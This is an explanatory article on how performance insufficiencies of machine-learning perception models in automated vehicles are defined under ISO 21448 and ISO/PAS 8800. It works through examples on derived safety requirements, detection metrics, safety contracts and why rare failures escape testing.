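# Performance Insufficiencies of Machine-Learning Models in Automated Driving: How They Are Found, Traced to Causes and Used to Revise Safety Properties

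## What a performance insufficiency is

In road-vehicle safety engineering, a performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that can contribute to hazardous behaviour even when no part of the vehicle has failed. The term comes from ISO 21448, the International Organization for Standardization's standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), written for systems that rely on sensors and complex processing to understand their surroundings (ISO, 2022). Automated vehicles, the leading example, perceive the road largely through machine-learning models, which engineers train on examples instead of programming by hand. These models have unintended limits, many of which are found only in testing or on the road.

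Suppose a car with automated braking drives toward a low sun, and a broken-down van stands in its lane. The camera works and the processor runs the detection software exactly as the developers built it, but the detector reports an empty lane. This is a performance insufficiency rather than a malfunction. The software company itemis explains the difference in its glossary with a similar example, a camera that misses an obstacle in low sun.

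### Faults, gaps in the specification and limits of performance

If a loose connector had blanked out every second image, or a programming error had mixed up two variables, the case would fall under ISO 26262, an older standard on functional safety. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctioning behaviour of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. The standard's measures address random hardware failures and systematic failures such as software bugs. Koopman and Widen (2024) point out in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* that this approach implicitly assumes that a system will be safe if it perfectly implements its design intent. The car in the evening sun is a counterexample, because it implements its design perfectly and still heads for the van.

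ISO 21448 defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. A functional insufficiency is either an insufficiency of specification or a performance insufficiency.

An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour in certain conditions. ISO gives the example of an adaptive cruise control whose incomplete headway requirement leaves the car too close to the vehicle in front. Koopman and Widen's list of incidents includes a starker example, the recall of a driving automation system that its developers had programmed to roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour. The intended behaviour itself was wrong, and no malfunction or sensor limitation was involved.

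A performance insufficiency, by contrast, is a limit on technical capability that has the same kind of effect. ISO's examples include a sensor's limited range, limited computing performance and misclassification by an algorithm.

A missed van can indicate either a performance insufficiency or a gap in the specification, depending on the requirements the developers wrote. If they required the detector to find stationary vehicles at 80 metres in all daylight, including low sun, and it only finds them at 30 metres, the detector has a performance insufficiency. If nobody considered glare when setting the required range, the specification has a gap, and a better detector would fix the problem only by chance. An engineer who confuses the two will retrain a model that met its requirements or rewrite requirements that were sound.

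ISO concedes that functional insufficiencies could be interpreted as systematic faults. It keeps them apart because the measures against them differ, so the boundary between the two standards is partly a division of labour. Analysis under one standard does not replace analysis under the other. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026) analyse a hands-off driving function that a perception component may switch on only when the road is suitable. Under ISO 26262, they rated unintended activation as "quality management", which brings no special safety requirements, because the driver remains responsible for control. Their SOTIF analysis of the same function found a hazard that could cause severe injuries and that a driver can normally, but not always, control. The example is constructed and its residual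 risk is assumed, but it shows how a team could complete its functional-safety work correctly and still leave a perception limit unexamined.

### Vehicle level and element level

ISO 21448 applies these terms at two levels. The vehicle level concerns what the whole car does, such as braking, steering and keeping a distance. The element level concerns the parts that make this possible, such as a camera, an object detector or a trajectory planner. The standard's scope covers insufficiencies of specification at the vehicle level, and insufficiencies of specification or performance at the element level. A note to the definitions also allows for performance insufficiencies of the vehicle as a whole.

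Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, give examples of insufficiencies at the vehicle and element levels. Specifying inadequate braking for a given scenario is an insufficiency of specification at the vehicle level. Specifying a detection range too short for the roads the car will use is an insufficiency of specification at the element level. An object detector that finds too few obstacles has a performance insufficiency at the element level, the category that includes most limits of learned models.

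An insufficiency at the vehicle level leads directly to hazardous behaviour once conditions activate it. An insufficiency at the element level first leads to a wrong or inadequate output of that element, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. This output contributes to hazardous behaviour, either alone or together with the outputs of other elements. The detector has a single-point functional insufficiency if its failure to detect the van is enough to cause hazardous behaviour, and a multiple-point one if the car behaves hazardously only when the radar also misses the van.

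A limit counts as a performance insufficiency only if it contributes to hazardous behaviour or, in ISO's fuller wording, to an inability to deal with foreseeable indirect misuse, such as a driver who has stopped watching the road. A detector that cannot tell two breeds of dog apart has a limit but probably not a performance insufficiency. ISO calls a limit a *potential* performance insufficiency until someone has established its connection to a hazard.

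### Triggering conditions and the operational design domain

The car may have driven past a hundred stationary vehicles without trouble, but on this evening the light was different. ISO uses the term "triggering condition" for a specific condition of a scenario that sets off such a reaction. A scenario is a sequence of scenes over time, with the actions and events that connect them. A triggering condition may combine several factors, such as low sun, a pale van and a wet windscreen. Direct misuse, such as switching on a motorway function in a city street, can also be a triggering condition.

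Only conditions that affect the system's inputs can be triggering conditions. Czarnecki and Kuwajima separate these from conditions that affect whether a wrong reaction ends in harm. Low sun is in the first group because it changes the camera image. They place slippery asphalt only in the second, because it can make harm more likely by lengthening the stopping distance. The van belongs to both groups, since it appears in the image and is also what the car would hit. The engineer still has to find out which of the conditions affecting the inputs mattered, and the van's colour, for example, may have had nothing to do with the miss.

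Developers limit the conditions they must deal with by defining an operational design domain (ODD), which sets out the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to operate. They could exclude driving into a low sun, but this would give little protection unless the vehicle could detect the low sun and end automated driving safely. Koopman and Widen stress that in vehicles without a human driver, the automated system itself must by default enforce the ODD and respond acceptably if an unforeseen event takes the vehicle outside it.

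ISO 21448 also divides scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developers know a scenario and whether it leads to hazardous behaviour:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car meets a stationary van at noon and brakes, as in its tests | A test drive has shown that the car misses the van in low sun |
| **Unknown** | Nobody thought of a van draped in flags, and the car brakes for it anyway | The car would miss the van in low sun, and nobody has tried it |

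Finding a hazardous scenario moves it from unknown to known in this table but does not make the vehicle safer. Changing the system, or restricting where it may operate, makes the known scenario safe. The standard has separate clauses for evaluating known and unknown scenarios because developers can test known scenarios directly but can only search for unknown ones and estimate the remaining risk. Koopman and Widen describe the method as reducing the unknown hazardous area until no unreasonable risk is left. They add that it assumes developers can complete the specification well enough before deployment, and the robotaxi incidents they collect give some reason to doubt this.

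### How a learned detector works and how engineers score it

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "car" or "pedestrian" and a confidence score. It usually contains a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, a program compares the network's boxes with boxes that people have drawn and adjusts the numbers in small steps to reduce the differences. The network learns whatever regularities in the training images help it match the labels, without anyone writing a rule for, say, recognising a van in glare.

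Engineers divide the labelled images into three sets. They use training data to adjust the network and validation data to choose between versions and settings. They keep test data out of both steps so that they give a fair estimate of performance on unfamiliar images, provided the test images resemble those the car will encounter. "Validation" has a much broader meaning in ISO 21448, where it refers to assurance, based on examination and tests, that the vehicle will meet its acceptance criteria, which define tolerable risk.

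A detector can make two basic kinds of error: a false negative, where it misses an object, such as the van, and a false positive, where it reports an object that is not there or assigns the wrong class. ISO illustrates a triggering condition with a false positive in which an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes.

Two ratios summarise these errors. With TP for the number of correct detections, FP for false positives and FN for false negatives:

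- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported objects that are real
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the detector reports

If a detector returns 190 boxes for a test set with 200 vehicles, and 180 of the boxes are correct, its precision is 180/190, or about 95 per cent, and its recall is 180/200, or 90 per cent. Engineers can trade one for the other by changing the confidence score below which the system discards a box. With a lower threshold, the detector finds more vans but also mistakes more road signs for vehicles, which makes the car brake unnecessarily.

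A predicted box counts as correct if it fits the labelled box closely enough. The fit is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes score 1 and separate boxes score 0. If the label is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right, the shared area is 3,000 square pixels and the combined area is 5,000, so the IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector has found the van, but with a threshold of 0.75, the same box produces both a false positive and a false negative. A recall figure therefore means little without its IoU threshold. An average over 200 vehicles also does not show whether the 20 misses were scattered or all happened at sunset.

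### From root cause to hazardous behaviour

In this vocabulary, a causal chain of six links leads from a flaw in development to a dangerous manoeuvre. ISO 21448 supplies the middle and end of the chain. The newer specification for artificial intelligence, described below, deals particularly with the first link, the root cause of the insufficiency.

| Link | In the low-sun case |
|---|---|
| Root cause | The training data contain few vehicles seen against a low sun |
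| Insufficiency in the model | Recall for stationary vehicles falls sharply in glare |
| Triggering condition | The sun stands low behind the van as the car approaches |
| Wrong output | The detector returns no box for the van, image after image |
| Failure to compensate | No other sensor or check corrects the miss, and the planner receives an empty lane |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car does not brake |

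The root cause here is assumed. Careless labelling of glare images or a camera with too little dynamic range would produce the same miss, so tracing an error back to its cause requires separate analysis.

The hazard does not always lead to harm, because the van may drive off in time or the driver of the car may brake. ISO therefore treats the hazard as a *potential* source of harm, and counts an inattentive driver as a contributor to the harm, not its source.

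Compensation matters because detectors often miss objects in individual images. A car travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) that could first detect the van at 80 metres needs a constant deceleration of v²/2d to stop in time, where v is its speed and d is the remaining distance. At 80 metres this is 2.5 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. If the detector misses the van for one second, 60 metres remain and the car needs 3.3 metres per second squared. After two seconds it needs 5. After three seconds only 20 metres remain and it needs 10, more than ordinary tyres usually deliver on dry asphalt. At 20 images a second, the car can therefore compensate for 20 consecutive misses by braking somewhat harder, but after 60 it will hit the van.

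Czarnecki and Kuwajima centre their refinement of ISO's model on this. They think the standard's basic cause-and-effect model lacks the concepts to specify hazardous errors of this kind. They describe a hazardous error as a pattern over time, such as the total duration for which detection fails during an approach, whether in one stretch or several. They also trace how errors spread between the vehicle's components. A pattern of misses in perception may cause errors in predicting what other road users will do, and then errors in planning. They measure perception errors against ground truth, the actual state of the scene. Prediction and planning have no ground truth in that sense. An engineer can judge a planned manoeuvre only by its quality or by how far it departs from the desired policy, so planning errors are harder to define than perception errors.

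### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO 21448 includes the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms in its scope but gives little detail on how they arise in a learned model. *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle functions that use artificial intelligence, and concentrates on machine learning. It tailors ISO 26262 to address malfunctions. For functional insufficiencies, it builds on ISO 21448 and adds a causal model of how they arise in an AI system, from which developers derive safety requirements and measures to reduce risk. It also sets out a safety life cycle, a safety analysis method aimed at insufficiencies, and guidance on managing data sets, which covers requirements, design, verification and maintenance separately, much as they would be for software.

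ISO/PAS 8800 covers some systems that ISO 21448 does not. For example, it applies to an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance, while ISO 21448 does not, because the controller needs no information about the traffic around it. Hazard analysis stays with the vehicle-level standards. ISO/PAS 8800 sets no detailed requirements, such as a minimum recall for pedestrian detectors, because ISO considered the applications too varied and the technology too quick to change. Instead, ISO asks developers for a project-specific assurance argument, a reasoned case with evidence that the AI elements are safe enough.

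"PAS" stands for publicly available specification, a form of publication below a full International Standard. ISO has begun to replace this one. It marked the document for revision on 10 February 2026, abandoned two preliminary projects that would have split it into several PAS parts, and moved the work to a series of International Standards. On 7 October 2026 the responsible committee's programme gained two new projects, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements that hold for any AI technology. ISO still listed Part 1 as a preliminary item in March. Registration is an early stage, so the 2024 text remains the published one. The vocabulary may well change, since the 2024 scope uses the terms "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors", while the scope of the new series refers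 only to "AI errors".

### When the training data act as the specification

Distinguishing a gap in the specification from a limit of performance requires an identifiable specification. Conventional software usually has one. For a learned detector, the written requirement may be only "detect road users", and the training data supply the rest, such as what road users look like from different angles and in different light, and how much of one may be hidden behind a parked car. If those data contain no horse-drawn carriages and the detector misses one, engineers can defend calling the miss either a specification gap or a performance limit.

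The data set can be seen as part of the specification. The carriage is then like ISO's example of a specification gap, an uncommon road sign that the system cannot handle because the specification omits it. The data set can also be seen as a means of building the model. In that case, the requirement to detect road users already covers carriages, and the detector fails to meet it. This failure is a performance insufficiency with missing data as its root cause.

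ISO's definitions do not settle which kind of insufficiency this is, but they come with a helpful note, under which "specification" includes requirements that developers derive along the way, even if the organisation calls them something else. A written requirement that the training data contain a certain number of carriages would count. This suggests checking where in the design carriages were left out. If no requirement on the vehicle, the detector or the data ever covered them, the specification is insufficient, and the developers must first decide what the car should do when it meets one. If the requirements covered carriages but the collected images did not include them, the written specification was adequate and the detector has a performance insufficiency. If the detector's requirements covered carriages but the data requirements omitted them, both labels apply, at different places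 in the design.

A weakness of this approach is that a requirement as broad as "detect all obstacles" covers everything, so a team that writes vaguely will have no gaps in its specification and a great many performance insufficiencies. Published descriptions of incidents also rarely include the requirements. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that was following an articulated bus, tracked only the front half and drove into the rear half. The robotaxi had detected the rear half, but its tracking system discarded the detection. An outsider cannot tell whether the developers had required the tracker to handle articulated vehicles.

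## Stating the required safety properties before testing

Developers have to state what they require of a detector before they test it, because those requirements determine whether a missed van counts as a performance insufficiency. They start from a tolerable level of risk for the whole vehicle and work down to safety properties, which are measurable characteristics of a single model, such as a detection rate within 80 metres. Each step relies on assumptions, and if one is wrong, the car can be unsafe even though the detector meets all its requirements.

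### Acceptance criteria, validation targets and performance targets

An acceptance criterion defines the absence of an unreasonable level of risk. It can be a number that developers take from traffic statistics, such as an accident rate per kilometre. It can also be a comparison. For example, ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering correction by a lane-keeping assistant with a gust of side wind, a disturbance that drivers can control.

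A validation target is a value that developers use to argue that the vehicle meets an acceptance criterion, for example no hazardous behaviour during an endurance run of a certain length. One criterion may need several targets. According to *Strategies to Define Reasonable Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets for SOTIF Assurance* (2023), the criterion is often a tolerable number of deaths, injuries or damage events per hour or mile, and the target is the number of hours or miles of driving needed to show that the vehicle meets it.

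A performance target is a limit for one element of the vehicle, derived from the acceptance criterion. ISO 21448 uses the term without defining it, as Patel and Jung (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*. Their target caps the average share of wrong detections among those that a lidar (laser-scanning) detector passes to the motion planner. They leave the derivation of the cap's value to the vehicle-level safety argument.

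Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, follow the derivation at vehicle level for automatic emergency braking, using an example from an annex of ISO 21448. The hazardous behaviour is braking for an obstacle that does not exist, because the car behind may then run into the braking car. As a benchmark they take rear-end collisions caused by human drivers, which unintended braking must not exceed in frequency. The average distance between such collisions is

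B = M / A

where M is the distance that all vehicles in the market travel in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. With invented figures of 600 billion kilometres and 300,000 collisions, B is 2 million kilometres. Developers can add a safety factor to make the criterion stricter.

Betschinske and colleagues convert this criterion into a test distance using the Poisson distribution, which assumes that unintended braking events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. If a car brakes unintentionally once every B kilometres on average, the probability that it covers a distance d without such an event is e^(−d/B). This probability falls to 5 per cent when d is about three times B, so 6 million kilometres without an event would support the criterion at 95 per cent confidence.

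The benchmark is stricter than necessary in that many unintended braking events end without a collision. But it is too lenient in that emergency braking cannot prevent every rear-end collision and might therefore cause more than it prevents.

The example also counts braking events, although risk by definition concerns harm to people. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (Putze, Westhofen and colleagues, 2023) traces this imprecision to the standard, which applies the term "acceptance criterion" to hazards, hazardous behaviour and hazardous events. The standard also never defines hazardous behaviour, on which its definition of a hazard depends. The paper proposes defining a hazard as a potential source of harm, and hazardous behaviour as behaviour that can lead to a hazard. Until ISO adopts similar definitions, developers have to specify for themselves what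 they are counting.

### The safety contract

A limit on collisions per kilometre does not tell a developer what a detector must do with an image. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, bridges the gap with a safety contract, which pairs assumptions about the input with guarantees about the output:

for every input i in I: A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of all possible inputs, and M(i) is the output of the learned model, including any post-processing, for input i. A(i) is true if the input meets the assumptions about the operating domain and technical context, for example daylight, a clean lens and a van within 80 metres. G(i, M(i)) is true if the output meets the guarantees, for example a box that fits the van with an IoU of at least 0.5.

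The arrow means "implies", so the contract does not restrict the output when the input falls outside the assumptions. A detector that misses every object at night could still fulfil a contract that assumes daylight. Developers therefore need a separate argument that the assumptions are valid and continue to hold while the car is driving.

No developer can prove the contract for every image a camera might take, and a learned detector will break it for some of them. Burton therefore replaces "for every input" with a probability:

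(sum of P(i) over inputs for which A and G both hold) / (sum of P(i) over inputs for which A holds) ≥ AC

P(i) is the probability of input i in the operational design domain, and these probabilities add up to 1 over all inputs. The fraction is the probability that the guarantees hold, given that the assumptions hold. AC is the lowest tolerable value of that probability. Burton named it after the acceptance criterion, but it is closer to a performance target because it applies to the learned component and not to the risk of the whole car.

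Suppose low sun accounts for 2 per cent of the inputs that meet the assumptions, and the detector finds the van in half of these and in all the others. The fraction is then 0.98 + 0.01 = 0.99. If AC is 0.98, the detector passes, although it misses the van in half of the low-sun images. A developer worried about glare needs a separate contract for it.

Nobody knows P(i) exactly for a public road, so developers use a measured failure rate λ, the fraction of test samples that violate the guarantees among those that meet the assumptions. They check that 1 − λ > AC. This calculation gives every sample the same weight, so Burton recommends choosing samples that reflect the expected mix of conditions.

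Developers gather further evidence by checking the model against validation targets. For each property of interest, they calculate a value E(S, M) from a set of samples S and check that it reaches its target VT. They may calculate a pass rate on one set of images and a measure of robustness on another. Even if the model reaches every target, developers can only infer from the samples that 1 − λ reaches AC. Burton calls this inference a "leap of faith", which well-chosen evidence makes as small as possible.

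### Kinds of safety property

Burton considers a requirement such as "detect a pedestrian in the road" superficial. Developers also have to state what counts as a pedestrian, at what distance and level of occlusion the model must detect one, and how many misclassifications in a row the car can tolerate. The following table applies Burton's types of property to the van detector, with invented figures.

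| Kind of property | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| The task | Detect cars, vans and lorries up to 80 metres away and up to half hidden |
| Accuracy and error rates | Find at least 95 per cent of them in each set of test images, with an IoU of at least 0.5 |
| Successive errors | Never miss the same vehicle in more than 20 images in a row |
| Robustness | Keep to these limits despite glare, rain and sensor noise |
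| Confidence | Of the boxes with a confidence score of 0.8, about 80 per cent are correct |

The limit of 20 images corresponds to the one-second gap that the car could still make up for in the earlier braking calculation. An average detection rate cannot replace such a limit. Burton argues that post-processing can often filter out sporadic errors but may have more trouble with consecutive ones. False negatives may also be harder to catch in post-processing than false positives, so developers may accept more scattered false positives in exchange for fewer false negatives.

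Robustness concerns small changes in the input. Some arise naturally, for example from different lighting or sensor noise, and an attacker may design others to fool the model. The confidence requirement matters if a later component uses the score to decide how much to rely on a detection. It applies only to boxes the detector returns, so a detector with perfectly accurate scores may still miss many vans.

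For pedestrians, Burton combines several of these properties in one criterion. Within any sequence of N images, the model must detect each pedestrian in the critical range often enough, and locate the pedestrian accurately enough, to avoid a collision. The project team has to set N, the critical range, the detection rate and the permitted deviation in position.

### From missed stop signs to a detection rate

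Hawkins (2025) supplies such numbers in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, an illustration written for BSI, the British standards body. The component is a camera-based traffic sign detector in an automated vehicle. Software first evens out the lighting in each image and may reject unusable images. The detector then draws boxes around the signs and classifies them. Its results go into an object database together with information from other channels, and a decision component uses the database to choose the car's actions.

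Developers start with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, which comes from a vehicle-level safety analysis. They divide it by the number of stop signs they expect the car to encounter over that distance to get the tolerable probability of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives neither number. If the limit were one miss and the car encountered 500 signs, the probability would be 1 in 500, or 0.2 per cent.

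The camera records each sign in many frames as the car approaches, so the system architect can specify how many detections per sign the car needs for a safe response. The required distance depends on the highest speed the car may be travelling at and on its worst-case braking. From these considerations Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements:

- The detector must find stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95 per cent of the frames in which one exists within 80 metres.
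- Where no stop sign exists, it must not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- It must place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.

The 80-metre distance depends on an assumption about speed. A car travelling at 20 metres per second, as in the van example, can stop within that distance by braking gently, but at 30 metres per second it must brake hard, at 5.6 metres per second squared. In a safety contract, the maximum speed would be listed among the assumptions, where an engineer who later raised it would notice the consequence.

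The wording on false detections may prohibit only those to which the model assigns a confidence above 99 per cent, or it may require the model to report no sign in more than 99 per cent of the frames without one. The second meaning seems more likely, but it permits a false detection in almost one in a hundred of these frames. At 20 frames a second, that is about one every five seconds. If the car reacted only after three consecutive detections, and false detections were independent from frame to frame, it would react wrongly about once in 14 hours. However, they may not be independent, because an advertising board that resembles a stop sign may cause false detections in many consecutive frames.

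The 95 per cent requirement has the same problem. If a car passes 20 stop signs and the camera records each in 80 frames, the detector can reach 95 per cent by missing each sign in four scattered frames, which is harmless, or by finding 19 signs in every frame and never finding the twentieth. In the second case, the car would drive past one stop sign in 20. With 500 signs per 1,000 miles, it would miss 25, when only one is permitted.

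How strongly the misses cluster determines which outcome is closer to the truth. Successive frames show the same sign behind the same branch in the same light, and Patel and Jung warn that the frames of one continuous recording are not independent of each other. If they were independent, the probability of missing the sign in five given frames in a row would be 0.05^5, or about 3 in 10 million. If a miss in the first frame always meant a miss in the next four, the probability would be 5 per cent, 160,000 times as high. A particular detector lies somewhere between these extremes, and only measurements on whole approaches to a sign can show where.

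A requirement for each sign would remove the ambiguity. It could require the detector to find each sign in a certain number of frames before the car reaches the last point at which it can brake comfortably, and allow the detector to fail to do so for no more than one sign in 500. Hawkins describes the elements of such a requirement but does not include them in the three requirements listed above.

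### A composite score for three requirements

Developers cannot train a network directly on safety requirements stated in metres and missed signs, so Hawkins translates them into two requirements for the machine-learning component. The first sets a minimum mean average precision (mAP) of 0.90 for detecting stop signs. The second requires the same minimum across a range of conditions.

Average precision summarizes the trade-off between precision and recall as the area under the precision-recall curve across all confidence thresholds, for a chosen IoU threshold. Developers usually average it over several object classes. Hawkins uses the score as a weighted combination of the requirements on misses, false detections and position.

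Meeting the minimum score does not guarantee a detection rate of 95 per cent. Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of the stop signs without a single false detection and never finds the rest, whatever the threshold. Its precision is 1 up to a recall of 0.90, so the area under the curve is 0.90 and the detector passes, even though it misses 10 per cent of the signs. Because precision never exceeds 1, the area can never exceed the highest recall the detector reaches. Raising the minimum to 0.95 would therefore guarantee a recall of at least 95 per cent, but only at the lowest threshold, where false detections are most numerous, and the car may well operate at a higher threshold.

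Hawkins recognises that developers have to justify the choice of 0.90. For position, the proposed justification is to calculate distances from the video images and show that an IoU that violates the mAP requirement also violates the 1.2-metre limit. This would show that the score is no stricter than necessary. For safety, developers need to show the converse, that any box more than 1.2 metres out of place also fails the IoU test.

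This converse may not hold. Suppose the software estimates a sign's distance from its apparent size. A box with the right centre and shape and an IoU of 0.75 could be 13 per cent too narrow, so the software would place a sign 80 metres away at about 92 metres. A map or another sensor could correct the estimate, but the 1.2 metres would then be a property of the combined system. It would be safer to set separate requirements for recall, false detections and position error, measured at the confidence threshold the car will use, and to use mAP as an aid for comparing models.

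### Ranges of conditions and the data they demand

The second machine-learning requirement covers rain and fog (each none, low, medium or high), glare (none, or at angles of 0, 30 and 60), ambient light (normal, bright or dark), obscuration of the sign (none, 10 per cent or 50 per cent) and damage to it (none, minor or severe). Hawkins describes the list as simplified. The list gives no physical values for words such as "medium", so two engineers could disagree about whether a foggy morning with 100 metres of visibility falls within the range.

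From the two requirements Hawkins derives five requirements for the data and shows how developers could check each of them:

| Requirement for the data | What the developers do |
|---|---|
| Images sufficiently represent those of the vehicle's own camera | Use images from a different camera with comparable performance and identical resolution |
| Images show only road signs found in the UK | Collect images in Germany and remove those with signs that do not apply in the UK |
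| Each box encloses the whole sign, even if something hides part of it | Train the staff who label the images and check random samples |
| Every kind of sign appears equally often | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and use fewer of the many speed-limit signs |
| Images represent every viable combination of the listed conditions | Add synthetic images, because too few show heavy rain |

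The first requirement has no pass mark, since "sufficiently" doesn't specify how different the cameras may be. The last one is measurable but demanding. Multiplying the steps in the list gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, some of which will not be viable. The collection contains about 52,000 images in 43 classes, or roughly 1,200 per class, and the developers set aside a fifth of them for internal testing. Even if every image showed a different combination, the average class could not cover them all. Much of the coverage would have to come from synthetic images, for which Hawkins uses simple mathematical models of fog and generative AI for glare and rain. The evidence for rare combinations therefore depends on how closely the synthetic weather resembles real weather.

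### The fog test

The developers train many candidate models, starting from a network from an autonomous truck. They keep the candidates that meet both machine-learning requirements on the internal test data and select the one with the best trade-off between missed signs and false detections. People who took no part in development then assemble a separate verification set, with additional images from the extremes of each range and of combinations of conditions that are hard for human drivers, such as partly hidden signs in fog and low light.

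Hawkins identifies fog as particularly challenging for the vehicle's sensing technology. To find where the model fails, the testers add increasing amounts of artificial haze to the images. They use DeepCert, a method that combines testing with formal verification. The selected model meets the required mAP of 0.90 only up to a haze perturbation of 0.5.

The requirement covers fog up to "high", but Hawkins does not say where 0.5 lies on that scale. If "high" means haze stronger than 0.5, the model fails the requirement for part of the fog range it covers. Hawkins also wants to show that the model is no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog, but reports no measurement of human drivers to compare with the 0.90.

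Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers who find that a model meets a requirement for only part of its inputs must report this to the team responsible for the encompassing system, the larger system that contains the model. That team could restrict the car to driving in lighter fog, but the car would then have to recognise when the fog became too dense. A haze setting in an image-processing program is little help with this until someone converts it into something the car can measure on the road, such as visibility in metres.

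## Why insufficiencies stay hidden until test or operation

Hawkins's testers found the detector's limit in fog because fog was already on their list of conditions. Other insufficiencies are found much later, for five reasons. Developers have no complete specification to check a learned model against, and they do not know how often the car will meet each condition. Failures cluster in particular conditions, so an average across all conditions hides them. Some errors matter only once the car acts on them. The roads, the objects on them and the car's own sensors also change after release.

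### No complete specification to inspect

A reviewer can find some mistakes in ordinary software without running it. If the program has branches for stop signs and traffic lights but none for a road worker holding up a "slow" paddle, the reviewer can see the gap in the code. A neural network has no such branches, and the reviewer could not tell from reading its millions of parameters whether it recognises the road worker.

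The reviewer could look through the training images instead, but they are only a sample of what the camera may see. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues, 2021), a white paper written largely by engineers from the aviation, rail and car industries, calls the resulting shortfall the estimation error. This is the gap between the best function the training data allow and the best one the chosen type of model could represent. Even that second function may differ from the ideal one, which would give the right answer for every image, and nobody has the ideal function for comparison.

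Writing longer requirements helps only up to a point. Burton considers it infeasible to specify the correct output for every possible input in all but the most trivial applications. *CoLT-Drive* (2026), a benchmark of rare objects in driving scenes, gives the example of a plastic bag, a shopping cart, a fallen tree and a road-closed sign, which are all unusual objects in the car's lane but call for different responses. A requirement to detect "unusual objects" covers all four but doesn't distinguish the bag, which the car can probably drive over, from the tree. Separate requirements for each would still leave out objects that nobody anticipated.

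### Nobody knows what the car will meet

A failure rate measured in a test may not hold on public roads, because nobody knows the exact probability of each input there. Developers may not even know which conditions to consider. In *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, Adee (2023) studied why a lidar-based system missed vehicles. The initial causal model, based on expert knowledge, included occlusion, reflections and weather. Statistical tests on the recorded data then pointed to traffic density, which the model had left out. Testing this system in every kind of weather could still have missed the effect of dense traffic. Adee adds that known conditions can combine into an unknown one, as when dense traffic and occlusion occur together.

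Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, measured how much a detector's results can depend on the choice of test images. They trained the same type of detector separately on several image collections and tested each version on all of them. Two of the collections, Cityscapes and BDD100K, show street scenes, and BDD100K is the more varied, with night, rain and snow. In their table, the detector trained on Cityscapes reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 0.402 on Cityscapes but only 0.025 on BDD100K. The detector trained on BDD100K reached 0.298 on BDD100K and 0.275 on Cityscapes. The paper's text swaps the 0.025 and 0.275, but the table's headings fit the abstract better. Different names for the same objects explain little of the drop, since matching labels more leniently raised the 0.025 only to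 0.040.

### How rare encounters escape a test campaign

Suppose, for illustration, that a car encounters a boat on a trailer crossing a junction at dusk once per million kilometres on average, and that the model fails in half of these encounters. In a test campaign of 500,000 kilometres, the expected number of encounters is 0.5 and the expected number of failures is 0.25. Under the Poisson assumptions used earlier for unintended braking, the probability of no failure during the campaign is e^(−0.25), or about 78 per cent. This includes a 61 per cent chance that the test cars never encounter the boat and a 17 per cent chance that they do and the model handles it correctly, which the developers may well record as a success.

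After release, a fleet of 3,000 cars that each drive 200 kilometres a day covers 600,000 kilometres daily, more than the whole test campaign. On average, the fleet would have about one failure every three days. Testers would have to drive about 6 million kilometres for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure, a distance the fleet covers in ten days.

A car has to cope with many rare conditions. If there were 40 of them, each as rare and as troublesome as the boat, the developers would find about nine on average during the campaign and miss 31. They might take this as a sign that their testing had been thorough. Even if they fixed all nine, the other 31 would cause about nine failures a day across the fleet.

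The 78 per cent figure also assumes that the condition is equally common everywhere. Suppose instead it is ten times as common in a tenth of regions and absent from the rest. If each campaign stays in one region, about 91 per cent of campaigns will produce no failure, although the average exposure is the same.

### Averages hide clustered failures

Burton points out that a large enough sample would give a good estimate of the failure rate if every input were equally likely to cause a failure, which is not the case for learned models. An average can hide failures on rare objects, as it did for low sun in the safety-contract example. In the simulated data set that Embacher, Holtz and colleagues (2025) built for *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection*, ambulances make up 0.9 per cent of the objects, so a detector that missed every ambulance and found everything else would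 still have a recall of 99.1 per cent. Giving each of the seven object classes equal weight in the average would expose the problem, but only because ambulances have their own class, which vehicles in low sun usually do not.

Some datasets leave out even more rare objects because their makers choose the scenes in advance or include only a few rare categories. *SearchAD* (2026) addresses this with manual annotations of rare objects in unfiltered recordings.

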